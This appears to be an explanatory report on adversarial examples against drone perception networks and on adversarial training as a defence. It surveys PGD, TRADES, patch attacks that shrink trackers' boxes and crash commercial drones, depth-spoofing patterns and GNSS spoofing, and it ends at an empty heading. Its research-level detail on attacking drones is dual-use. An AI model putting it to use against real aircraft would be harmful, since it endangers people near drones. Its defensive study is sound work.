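# Adversarial training as a defence for AI-based drone perception: how much it helps and where it fails

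## How do drones use neural networks to see and steer, and how can those networks be fooled?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Some drones are flown by a person with a remote control, while others do part of the work themselves using neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers (the parameters) until the outputs match the correct answers. These networks detect cars and people in the camera image, follow a chosen target, estimate the distance to a wall and, in some designs, choose the next manoeuvre.

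An attacker can push a neural network's output far from the right answer by altering its input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains the network on such inputs with their correct labels. How well this protects a drone depends on which network the attacker targets, how the altered input reaches it, and what the attacker knows.

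### The learned parts of a drone

An object detector takes in a camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "car", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software discards any box that scores below a threshold, often 0.5. The YOLO family of fast detectors also computes an "objectness" score, the estimated chance that a box contains any object, and attacks that hide objects often try to lower this score.

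*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how person-following drones use a target tracker, a network that follows a single target. The tracker compares a template frame, which shows the target at the start, with the current frame. It then outputs candidate boxes with a confidence for each, and the drone keeps the best one. Ordinary control code turns the drone to keep the box in the centre of the picture and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. The drone can use box size to control its distance because a person twice as far away appears half as tall in the image. Anything that shrinks the box therefore makes the drone fly closer.

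A depth estimator usually works from two cameras side by side. For each point in the left image, it looks for the same point in the right image. The sideways shift between the two gives the distance, since near things shift more than far ones. The estimator outputs a distance for every pixel, which the obstacle-avoidance software uses to brake or swerve.

Some networks skip these intermediate steps. DroNet takes one forward-facing image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. PULP-Frontnet, which runs on a palm-sized drone, takes a 160-by-96-pixel image and outputs a person's three-dimensional position and the angle they are facing. The flight controller converts those four numbers into the next waypoint. A reinforcement-learning policy skips the most steps, taking whatever inputs the designer provides (an image, the drone's speed, its position relative to the goal) and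 outputting an action. It learns which actions earn reward by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

A mistake by DroNet or a control policy affects how the aircraft moves, whereas a mistake by a detector may only leave a car out of a report.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write *f* for the network, *x* for the input, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from *y*. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

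maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss on fixed inputs, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The limit ε on the size of that change, ‖δ‖, is called the perturbation budget. For images, ‖δ‖ most often means the largest change to any single pixel. Nobody can compute the exact maximum loss within this budget for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in directions that raise the loss and brings the result back within the budget after each step.

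Small changes to an image can fool a detector. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, computed a single pattern to lay over every frame of a video, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. They computed it from footage of vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The detector's median accuracy score fell by more than 95%. This shows that one pattern can work at many distances, but the footage shows vehicles from the side, so the result is weak evidence about aerial views.

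Two variations matter for drones. The first targets steering networks, which output numbers rather than class labels, so the attacker tries to shift the output as far as possible or by at least a chosen amount. The second is the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern on or near an object. The patch is limited in area, but the pixels inside it can take almost any value.

### What the attacker knows

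In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and parameters and can directly compute which changes to the input raise the loss. Van Lier and colleagues judge such attacks unlikely to succeed against a military system with layered security, but they list several ways an attacker could get the model: through an insider, by theft, by reverse engineering captured hardware, or by downloading it if the manufacturer used an open-source model. Researchers favour the white-box setting because it shows the worst case for the defender.

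An attacker without that access can build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works much less well on the target than on the original model. Xie and colleagues computed patterns that shrink a tracker's box and scored them on recorded drone video, using a strict measure that averages over many thresholds. Their best version averaged 53.6% against the trackers they built it for and 4.0% against other trackers. A simpler version, which happened to resemble a standing person, scored 13.1% on other trackers. Other black-box attackers send a model queries and learn from the answers, and grey-box attackers know part of the design.

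An attacker who knows the model may not know the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, and it can completely change the conclusion about whether that defence works. PercepGuard, a checker that raises an alarm when a tracked box behaves unlike a pedestrian, detected 60.7% of Xie and colleagues' plain attacks but 2.8% of those they designed against PercepGuard. PercepGuard does not use adversarial training, but the same test applies to any defence.

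### How researchers keep score

The standard measure for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. mAP accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and averages over the classes. Model confidence is a finer measure. For example, if a patch lowers a car's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car, but the patch has had an effect.

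Papers define attack success rate differently, so readers should check the definition in each one. It may be the share of previously detected objects that the network no longer detects, the share of images on which a steering output changes by a set amount, or the share of flights in which the drone ends up closer than a set distance. Success rates of 80% in two papers are not comparable unless both use the same definition.

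Mission success, the share of flights that reach their goal without a crash, is the measure closest to what an operator cares about, but few studies report it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) criticises current work on drone vision for focusing narrowly on detection scores, which don't show how a visual error spreads through the autopilot and the mission plan to the flight itself. Because a network that ignored its camera would be perfectly robust but useless, all of these measures need to be reported alongside clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs that nobody has attacked.

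### Pixels altered in the data link

If a drone sends its video over Wi-Fi to a computer that runs the network, an attacker who gets into that link can alter the frames. Marcello's (2025) lecture slides on a 2022 paper by Tian and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe this kind of attack on DroNet. In the white-box attack, hardly visible changes could move the predicted collision probability from 0 to 1. The attacker has to work quickly because new frames keep arriving. A one-step attack took about 0.1 seconds per image on a workstation, while a slower one, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, took about 7.4 seconds. The tests used stored images rather than a drone in flight.

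An attacker needs full knowledge of the model to build the change, but only access to the camera or its output stream to use it. However, someone who can rewrite a drone's video has already broken into the system and may have simpler ways to do harm. Jia, Li and colleagues point out in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks* that trackers are vulnerable to the same kind of change.

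### A patch on an object

An attacker can fool the network with a printed patch without hacking the drone. This takes a printer, physical access to the scene, and a pattern that still works when the light, distance and angle change.

The early demonstration from the air is now history as far as the detector goes (YOLOv3 dates from 2018), but the experiment is still one of the more careful ones. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, fitted three cars with patches, with full knowledge of the detector. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof; the other was a set of three long strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres and a street from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres. Mean objectness scores fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the patch and the light. (Their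 text puts the top of the range at 85%, but the largest fall in their table is 80%.)

In the drone footage, the roof patch cut the score by 79% for a blue car in shade, 49% for a grey car in the sun and 25% for a white car in the sun. The test had only one car per condition, so we can't tell whether paint, light or something else caused the differences. The strips worked better than the roof patch when the team digitally added both to images of the street, but worse on the real street, an early sign that digital results need checking outdoors.

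Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, objected that Du and colleagues had relied on satellite-like views. They instead used VisDrone, a public collection of more than 10,000 images from drone cameras, to train two sizes of YOLOv5, another detector that newer ones have since replaced, to find cars, trucks, buses and people. They then pasted an adversarial patch onto every object, scaled to 30% of the object's box. Over all classes, mAP fell from between 0.64 and 0.71 to between 0.11 and 0.16. Patches of random noise lowered it to between 0.40 and 0.45. Nearly half of the damage therefore came from covering up part of the object, and a defence deserves credit only for what it recovers beyond that.

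When the patch grew from 20% to 30% of the bounding box, the share of previously detected cars that the detector missed rose from 41% to 78%. The patches also transferred well to YOLOv5 models with different starting parameters or the larger design, with success rates between 69% and 79%. Those models are closely related, though, and the team left transfer to unrelated detectors for future work and did not print any patches.

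Newer evidence comes from tests on trackers, including those in commercial drones. Xie and colleagues printed their pattern on an umbrella, which the person being followed points at the drone. They flew each of three commercial models ten times, without access to its software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and never crashed. Two lighter models that follow at about 2 metres did crash, the DJI Neo in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%, but only when the umbrella had the human-like design. The team also reports a 100% success rate in a white-box test, but this is weaker evidence than the commercial flights, even with only ten per model, because an experimenter carried the drone by hand and walked it forward as the tracker's box around the person shrank.

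### A patch on another drone

A patch on a car can affect only drones that fly past it. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting the patch on a second drone, which can place it anywhere in the victim drone's view. The attack aimed to make the neural network PULP-Frontnet output a position chosen by the attacker, so that the victim would fly there. This first paper tested the attack only on stored images. The best of its three methods searched for the patch's pattern and placement together, then refined the placement. Its average error was 42% lower than that of the joint search alone.

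The follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), tested the attack with two real drones. The researchers chose a path for the victim and measured how far it strayed. The victim was on average 0.57 metres from that path while following a person with no attacker around, 0.47 metres with the attacker alone, and 0.34 metres with both attacker and person. The researchers attribute part of the last result to the route that the person happened to walk. The fall from 0.57 to 0.47 metres is smaller than the spread within either run (about 0.25 metres), on a path only a metre wide. So the attack did distract the victim from the person, but it is some way from "full control", the goal of the first paper. It also requires white-box access to the victim's model, a second aircraft that knows where the victim is,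 and slow flight, because the patch catches the air.

### A pattern that misleads depth estimation

A stereo depth estimator works out how far away a point is from how far it shifts between the left and right images. For each pixel in the left image, the estimator compares pixels at different shifts in the right image and picks the closest match. If a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, shifts that differ by a multiple of *s* match almost equally well, so several distances seem equally plausible. This can happen without an attacker, for example when the cameras face a picket fence.

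In September 2026 the University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that this ambiguity affects both conventional algorithms and neural networks, across several sensors. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car register as closer than it was, enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement lists drones among the machines at risk but describes no test on one. Rampazzi's team altered the matching algorithm and the models themselves instead of adding more examples of bad patterns to the training data. They believe the fault is too deep for extra data to fix, which directly challenges the use of adversarial training for this kind of network.

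A simple repeated pattern does not always fool stereo depth estimation. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that a small patch with such a pattern at 7 metres still gave a reading of 7.1 metres. Their specially computed patches, however, fooled two leading stereo networks and a commercial depth camera. An earlier attack, *DoubleStar*, used light to create false obstacles in the depth estimates that drones rely on to avoid collisions. For either attack, the attacker must get the pattern or beam into the view of both cameras.

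### False position data

In GNSS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals so that the drone computes a wrong position, while its camera images are unaffected. The attacker needs radio equipment within range but no knowledge of any neural network. The benchmark *α³-SecBench* (2026) places attacks on raw sensor readings in a separate layer beneath perception, and warns that they can look like ordinary noise while degrading everything downstream. For a policy that takes position as an input, a false reading is an adversarial example with very few numbers to change. The natural limit on this attack is how many metres of error the attacker can introduce before another sensor reveals it, rather than a pixel budget.

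### What is different about the view from the air

Most research on adversarial examples uses photographs taken from ground level, but objects look smaller from a drone's height. Shrestha and colleagues removed every object that filled less than 0.05% of the image, or roughly 14 by 14 pixels in their 640-by-640-pixel images. A patch covering 30% of a bounding box of that size has about 60 pixels, which limits the attacker. It also leaves the detector less of the object to recognise.

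The view also changes as a drone climbs, banks and circles, whereas a street camera films cars from one side at one distance. Both the patch and the defence therefore have to work across a wide range of heights and angles. Du and colleagues held their drone at a fixed 60 metres, which spares the attacker most of this difficulty.

Labelled aerial images are scarcer than ground-level ones, which puts defences that need a lot of data at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues had 25,384 overhead images for their car detector, and VisDrone has about 10,000. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs used for the initial training of many detectors, has well over 100,000.

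The last constraint is the onboard computer. Shrestha and colleagues chose the smaller YOLOv5, which has 7.2 million parameters against the larger version's 46.5 million, to represent a drone with little processing power. PULP-Frontnet runs on its tiny aircraft in compressed form, with its parameters rounded to whole numbers. Defences that need a lot of extra computation on every frame are a poor fit, particularly for trackers, which tend to lose their target when processing slows. Adversarial training does its extra computation before take-off and adds nothing to the time per frame, which is much of its appeal for drones.

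## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training adjusts a network to reduce its loss on copies of its training images that contain noise designed to cause errors. Each copy keeps its original label because an image of a car still shows a car after the noise is added.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method down as a single problem:

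minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *f*θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

The symbol θ stands for the parameters of the network *f*, and (*x*, *y*) is a training image with its correct answer. As before, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the perturbation budget and *L* is the loss. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the most harmful change. The minimum outside is the designer's search for the parameters that make this harm, averaged over the training images, as small as possible.

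The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker picks δ after the designer has fixed θ. The objective therefore assumes a white-box attacker. Transfer attacks did less damage in tests by Mądry and colleagues. Their adversarially trained network was 50% accurate against a seven-step attack built on the network itself, and 64% accurate against one built on a separately trained copy. These figures come from CIFAR10, a set of tiny everyday photographs in ten classes, so they show how the method behaves but not how well it works on aerial images.

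### One training step

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD. For CIFAR10, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2. One training step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of images with their labels.
2. It shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget, to give the attack a random starting point.
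3. For every pixel, it works out whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by 2 in that direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8 away from its original value, the program moves it back to that limit. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has done them seven times.
6. It computes the loss on the finished images with the original labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss, and discards the attacked images.

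In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

*x*(next) = Π[ *x*(now) + α · sign(∇*L*) ]

where ∇*L* is the gradient (how strongly, and in which direction, the loss responds to each pixel), α is the step size and Π is the projection. When the same image comes up again later in training, the program builds a new attack from a new random start, against the parameters as they then stand.

The update in step 6 lowers the loss for one particular change to the image, but it may not lower the worst-case loss, because a different change may then be the worst one. Danskin's theorem implies that the update does lower the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

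They also tried training with a faster attack that takes one large step instead of several small ones. At larger budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, one step often lands close to where PGD would, so training with the faster attack does less harm.

Network size also matters, because classifying every altered copy of an image correctly takes a more complicated rule than classifying only the original. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on handwritten digits against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. Reading digits is much simpler than finding cars from the air, so we can't infer from this experiment how a compact drone network would fare. It does suggest that if a network is only just large enough for its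 task, designers can't expect to make it robust without enlarging it or losing accuracy.

### A worked example

For example, a model with two inputs might compute the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and report a car if the score is above zero. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the model correctly reports a car. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.6 reduces the score most by lowering the first input to 0.4, because its weight is positive, and raising the second to 1.6, because its weight is negative. The score falls to 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and the model no longer reports the car.

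For any model of this form, the worst-case score is the clean score minus the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8. A model with weights (1, 0) also scores 1 on the clean input, but its worst-case score is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, so it still detects the car.

Ordinary training doesn't favour either model on this example, because both have a clean loss of 0.31 with the logistic loss, a standard choice. Under attack, the loss is 1.17 for weights (2, −1) and 0.51 for weights (1, 0), so adversarial training favours (1, 0). Doubling (2, −1) to (4, −2) doesn't help, because it doubles the clean score to 2 but lowers the worst-case score to −1.6. Adversarial training favours weights that give a high score relative to their total size. The model achieves this by relying on inputs that are strongly related to the correct answer and ignoring those that mainly give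 the attacker a way to change the score.

A single update from the weights (2, −1), with a learning rate of 0.5, shows the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training on the clean input changes the weights to (2.134, −0.866), and the worst-case score is still negative, at −0.53. Adversarial training takes the same step on the attacked input (0.4, 1.6) and changes the weights to (2.138, −0.448), which brings the worst-case score just above zero, to 0.14. The second weight shrinks by more than half because the attack raised the input it multiplies to 1.6.

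Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data. With weights (2, −1), an attacker can bring the score to zero by changing each input by a third, but with weights (1, 0) the change has to be 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is called the margin. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the same effect in a deep network after PGD training on CIFAR10. The larger margins also made it easier for a separate check to tell attacked images from clean ones.

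### New attacks at every step, or a stored set

The procedure above builds its attacks during training, against the current network. A version that needs less computation attacks the trained network once, saves the attacked images, and fine-tunes the network on them. Many drone studies use this version and also call it adversarial training.

Stored attack images stay the same while the network changes, so they can stop being the strongest attacks on it. In the worked example, the stored image would be (0.4, 1.6), the best attack on weights (2, −1). A model with weights (−1, 2) scores 2.8 on that image, so it appears very robust. But a new attack on this model, (1.6, 0.4), lowers its score to −0.8, the same score the stored image gave the original model. Low loss on stored attacks therefore shows that the network can handle those images, but it is little evidence that the network can handle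 new attacks on its current parameters.

Mądry and colleagues say that training on attacks taken from other, similar networks is not an effective defence against a white-box attacker, because PGD can still reliably find adversarial examples for the resulting network. A stored set of adversarial images has much the same problem, since the images come from an earlier version of the network.

*SABER* (2025) replaced 10% of a self-driving car detector's training data with PGD images and fine-tuned the detector for two passes through the data. An adversarial object placed in the scene still caused a substantial drop in accuracy, even though the team had designed it against the original detector. The result fits the argument, because the detector had trained on faint pixel changes rather than adversarial objects, but it isn't proof, because 10% is a small share of the training data.

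The advantage of stored sets is that they can include attacks too slow to repeat on every training pass. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, fine-tuned two detectors on everyday photographs, with one attacked version of each image. Their image-specific attacks took 17 to 84 seconds per image. At 44 seconds each, rebuilding the attack for about 5,000 images on each of 50 passes would have taken one graphics card four months.

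### TRADES: weighing clean error against robustness

The min-max objective counts only the loss on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an alternative called TRADES, which lets the designer choose how much weight to give to robustness. It starts by splitting the error in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

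Robust error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when an attacker may use the whole budget. Clean error is the share it gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right with no attack, but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across it. In the worked example, the input (1, 1) counts towards the boundary error of the model with weights (2, −1), but towards none of the three errors for the model with weights (1, 0).

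TRADES then gives each part its own term:

minimise over θ: average of [ *L*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) + (1/λ) · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. A larger 1/λ gives the second term more weight. On CIFAR10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 27% to 51%, but reduced clean accuracy from 91% to 82%.

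With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 57% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The clean accuracy of TRADES was about two points lower. At least on small photographs, it gained a good deal of robustness for a small loss in clean accuracy.

The second term doesn't use the correct label, so Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can help to train it. That could suit drones, because labelled aerial images are scarce. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a drawback of ignoring the correct label. TRADES pulls the two outputs together even when the network has misclassified the clean image, which may make a wrong answer more stable. A later method, MART, therefore treats correctly and wrongly classified images differently.

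### Detectors have several losses to attack

An object detector can make several kinds of error for each object, while an image classifier can only get the label wrong. Winter and colleagues divide a typical detector's loss into three parts, which measure different errors. Classification loss covers the object's label, localisation loss covers the position and size of its box, and objectness loss covers whether the box contains anything. An attacker who raises the objectness loss on a parked car can hide it from the detector, and one who raises it on empty tarmac can make the detector report a car that isn't there.

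Developers therefore have to choose which loss the training attacks should raise. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found a problem with targeting the total loss. The changes that most increase the classification loss and those that most increase the localisation loss overlap only partly, and often pull a pixel in opposite directions. They therefore built two attacked versions of each image, one against each loss, and trained on whichever version gave the higher total loss. They rebuilt both for every batch, using a single attack step to save time.

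Zhang and Wang's method outperformed training against the total loss on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. Under an attack on the classification loss, mAP was 0.291 with their method, 0.183 with total-loss training and 0.015 for the ordinary detector. On clean images, mAP was 0.480 with their method and 0.387 with total-loss training, both well below the ordinary detector's 0.721.

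*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) adds that none of these losses has an upper limit, so one can grow large enough during training to outweigh the rest. The paper also balances the attack across object classes. This seems relevant to aerial images, where a car park may contain hundreds of cars but only two people.

The results also depend on how the detector's backbone was trained beforehand. The backbone is the large first part of the network, which turns the image into features for the later parts to use, and designers usually take it ready-trained from an image classifier. Using a backbone that has already been through adversarial training seems to help. *PBCAT* (2025) describes this as necessary for adversarial training to succeed on detectors, although Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch and still gained robustness. Their detectors lost a lot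 of clean accuracy, however, which suggests why later work prefers a robust backbone. Relying on one limits the choice of detector. *PBCAT* left out the YOLO family, which is popular on drones, because no such backbone was available and training one was beyond the scope of the work.

### Training against patches

A patch is limited by its area, so the training program has to choose its position and size as well as its pattern. *IPG* (2025) describes the usual method as making a stored set of patches beforehand and attaching them to training images at random. *IPG* then tested its trained detector on newly made patches, which is the minimum test for such a defence.

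Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained YOLOv10 to find people in ground-level photographs. For each labelled person, they pasted in an adversarial patch with a probability of 0.25, placing it at random inside the person's box and scaling it to between 75% and 90% of the box's shorter side. The label stayed "person", so the detector learned to find people in spite of the patch.

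If that probability is too low, the detector is trained on too few patches to learn from them. But if it is too high, the detector learns that a patch is part of what a person looks like and starts to report people wherever it finds one. An attacker could then cause false alarms by leaving printed patches on the ground. To test for this, Bayer and colleagues also pasted patches at random places in their test images, which lowers the score of any detector that has learned this shortcut. Their value of 0.25 worked for people seen from the ground, but cars seen from 60 metres up may need a different one.

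### Steering networks and flight policies

An attacker of a steering network such as DroNet tries to shift an angle rather than change a class. Suppose the score in the worked example is a steering angle, and the correct angle is 1. With weights (2, −1), the attacker can produce any angle from −0.8 to 2.8; with weights (1, 0), any angle from 0.4 to 1.6. The min-max objective still works with a loss such as the squared error, whose worst case here is 3.24 for the first set of weights and 0.36 for the second. Training narrows the attacker's range but can't eliminate it unless the network ignores its input, so the designer has to decide how large an error the aircraft can tolerate.

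Reinforcement learning is further from the original recipe because it has no correct answers to train on, only rewards. The usual formulation keeps the contest but replaces the loss with the total reward over a flight:

maximise over policies: minimum over adversaries of the expected total reward

The adversary can disturb the drone's observations, as GNSS spoofing does, or its actions, so that the drone carries out a slightly different manoeuvre from the one the policy ordered, as it might in a gust of wind. In both cases the effects build up, because a wrong move changes what the drone observes afterwards. The most harmful change may therefore look harmless at first and lead the drone into a bad position ten seconds later. An attack computed on one image at a time, like PGD in the procedure above, can miss such a change, so some researchers train the adversary as a second policy, which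 learns by trial and error alongside the first.

### What adversarial training guarantees

If a designer could solve the inner maximum exactly, a low enough training loss would prove that no allowed change fools the network on those training images. PGD finds only a strong attack, and there may be a stronger one. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, explain this in terms of bounds:

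loss that PGD finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound that a certified defence computes

Adversarial training lowers the quantity on the left, but this does not guarantee a reduction in the one in the middle. It therefore provides no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the gap on the left is small. They attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. In the original abstract, they promised a guarantee against "any adversary", but in the conference version, *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), they narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is the wording to rely on.

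Their results also show how much a robustness score depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR10 network classified 56% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50% under seven steps of PGD and 46% under twenty steps. Any such score is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a stronger attack may produce a lower score.

A certified defence computes a limit on the effect of any attack within the budget. The formula in the worked example is a simple certificate. It gives the exact worst case, which proves that the model with weights (1, 0) keeps reporting the car for every change up to 0.6, including changes that nobody has thought of. The exact worst case is too hard to compute for deep networks, so certified methods use a conservative bound instead. One approach builds every layer so that its output can't change by more than its input did, which limits how much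 the whole network's output can change.

Extending this to detectors is difficult. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified object detection as still at an early stage. A detector predicts box positions as well as classes and then deletes overlapping duplicates, so a limit on its raw scores doesn't easily guarantee that the car will appear in the final list. The paper's own detector limits the sensitivity of the classification part but not the box part, and has no certificate. Combining this design with adversarial training raised mAP under attacks not used in training by up to 0.15, compared with adversarial training on the standard design.

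A few detectors offer formal guarantees. Winter and colleagues list one from 2020 that uses median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. They also list ObjectSeeker, from 2023, which masks out possible patches. Running a detector many times per frame is difficult on a drone's onboard computer. A guarantee also covers only the type and size of change it was computed for, so a proof about pixel changes of up to 3% offers no protection against a printed sheet on a car roof.

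## How much does it protect object detectors against small changes across the whole image?

Adversarial training can restore most of a detector's accuracy under attacks like those in its training data, at least if the attacker designed the attack using the original detector and not the hardened one. The most detailed evidence comes from Winter and colleagues, who used everyday ground-level photographs. Few researchers have run comparable tests on aerial images.

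### Two detectors and four attacks

The team started from two detectors already trained on COCO. YOLOv3 (2018) predicts all its boxes in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN (2015) first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one. Both remain the most common targets in attack research. The team fine-tuned each detector on attacked images from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and scored it on separate test images from the same dataset. They left out patches because no common scale covers both a visible patch and a faint change to every pixel.

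The attacked images came from four attacks:

- OSFD distorts the features that the detector computes from each object, weakening the most important ones and strengthening their neighbours. Objects disappear, change label or appear where there are none.
- CAA changes the labels of objects, using knowledge of which objects usually appear together.
- EBAD also changes labels. It builds the attack on several detectors at once and adjusts the weight of each until the result fools the target.
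- PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image, which makes the detector report objects that don't exist and slows it down.

The brackets below show the strength settings for CAA and EBAD, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. EBAD's setting is the perturbation budget. CAA's limits only the change in a single step, and at a setting of 30 the largest change to any pixel averaged 56.

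Not all of these changes are small. EBAD (50) visibly ruins the picture. OSFD changes no pixel by more than 7, yet it scored worse than EBAD (10) on a measure designed to match what people notice. A low limit on how much each pixel can change therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to see.

The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 as a percentage, so 75.8 means 0.758 on the scale used so far.

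| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | CAA (30) | EBAD (10) | EBAD (50) | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| CAA (30) | 72.2 | 53.0 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| EBAD (10) | 75.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 66.2 |
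| EBAD (50) | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (50) | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

The OSFD attack cuts the original detector's mAP from 75.8 to 6.6. After training on OSFD images, the detector scores 69.1 under the same attack and loses only 2.3 points on clean images. The same training raises Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack from 3.4 to 67.4, but lowers its clean mAP by more, from 79.3 to 74.5.

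PhantomSponges does much less damage than the other attacks to begin with, and training on those attacks recovers only one to four points of it. Training on PhantomSponges itself recovers most of the loss, but the attack uses a single pattern, so the detector had probably already seen it in training. The team scored the detections but not the delay the attack causes, which could matter more on a drone that has to process every frame in time.

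### Why robustness carries over in one direction

A detector trained on a strong attack usually copes with weaker ones, while the reverse often fails. One reason is the size of the change. A budget of 50 permits every change that a budget of 10 permits, so

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ 10 of *L* ≤ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ 50 of *L*

Training that lowers the right-hand side of the inequality also limits how large the left-hand side can be, but the reverse isn't true. Results for the two EBAD settings fit this pattern. The detector trained on EBAD (50) scores 70.0 under EBAD (10), whereas the one trained on EBAD (10) scores only 39.3 under EBAD (50). The inequality is only a guide here, because a stored set of attacked images only samples the worst case.

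Attacks also differ in whether they mainly stop a detector from finding objects or make it misname them. Winter and colleagues measured these effects separately with a location score, which ignores labels, and a label score, the share of real objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. EBAD (50) lowers the original YOLOv3's location score from 79.6 to 64.0 but halves its label score, from 85.8 to 41.7, so the detector still finds most objects and misnames many of them. OSFD lowers the location score to 5.2.

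Training on EBAD images therefore improves a detector's ability to label objects under attack much more than its ability to locate them. Under OSFD attack, the detector trained on EBAD (10) scores 39.8 for location, compared with 73.8 for the one trained on OSFD. OSFD images disrupt both labelling and location, so training on them also helps against attacks that mainly change labels.

However, no attack is strongest in every respect. The OSFD-trained detector falls to 53.5 under EBAD (50), probably because its training did not include pixel changes that large.

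### Mixing attacks, and diluting them

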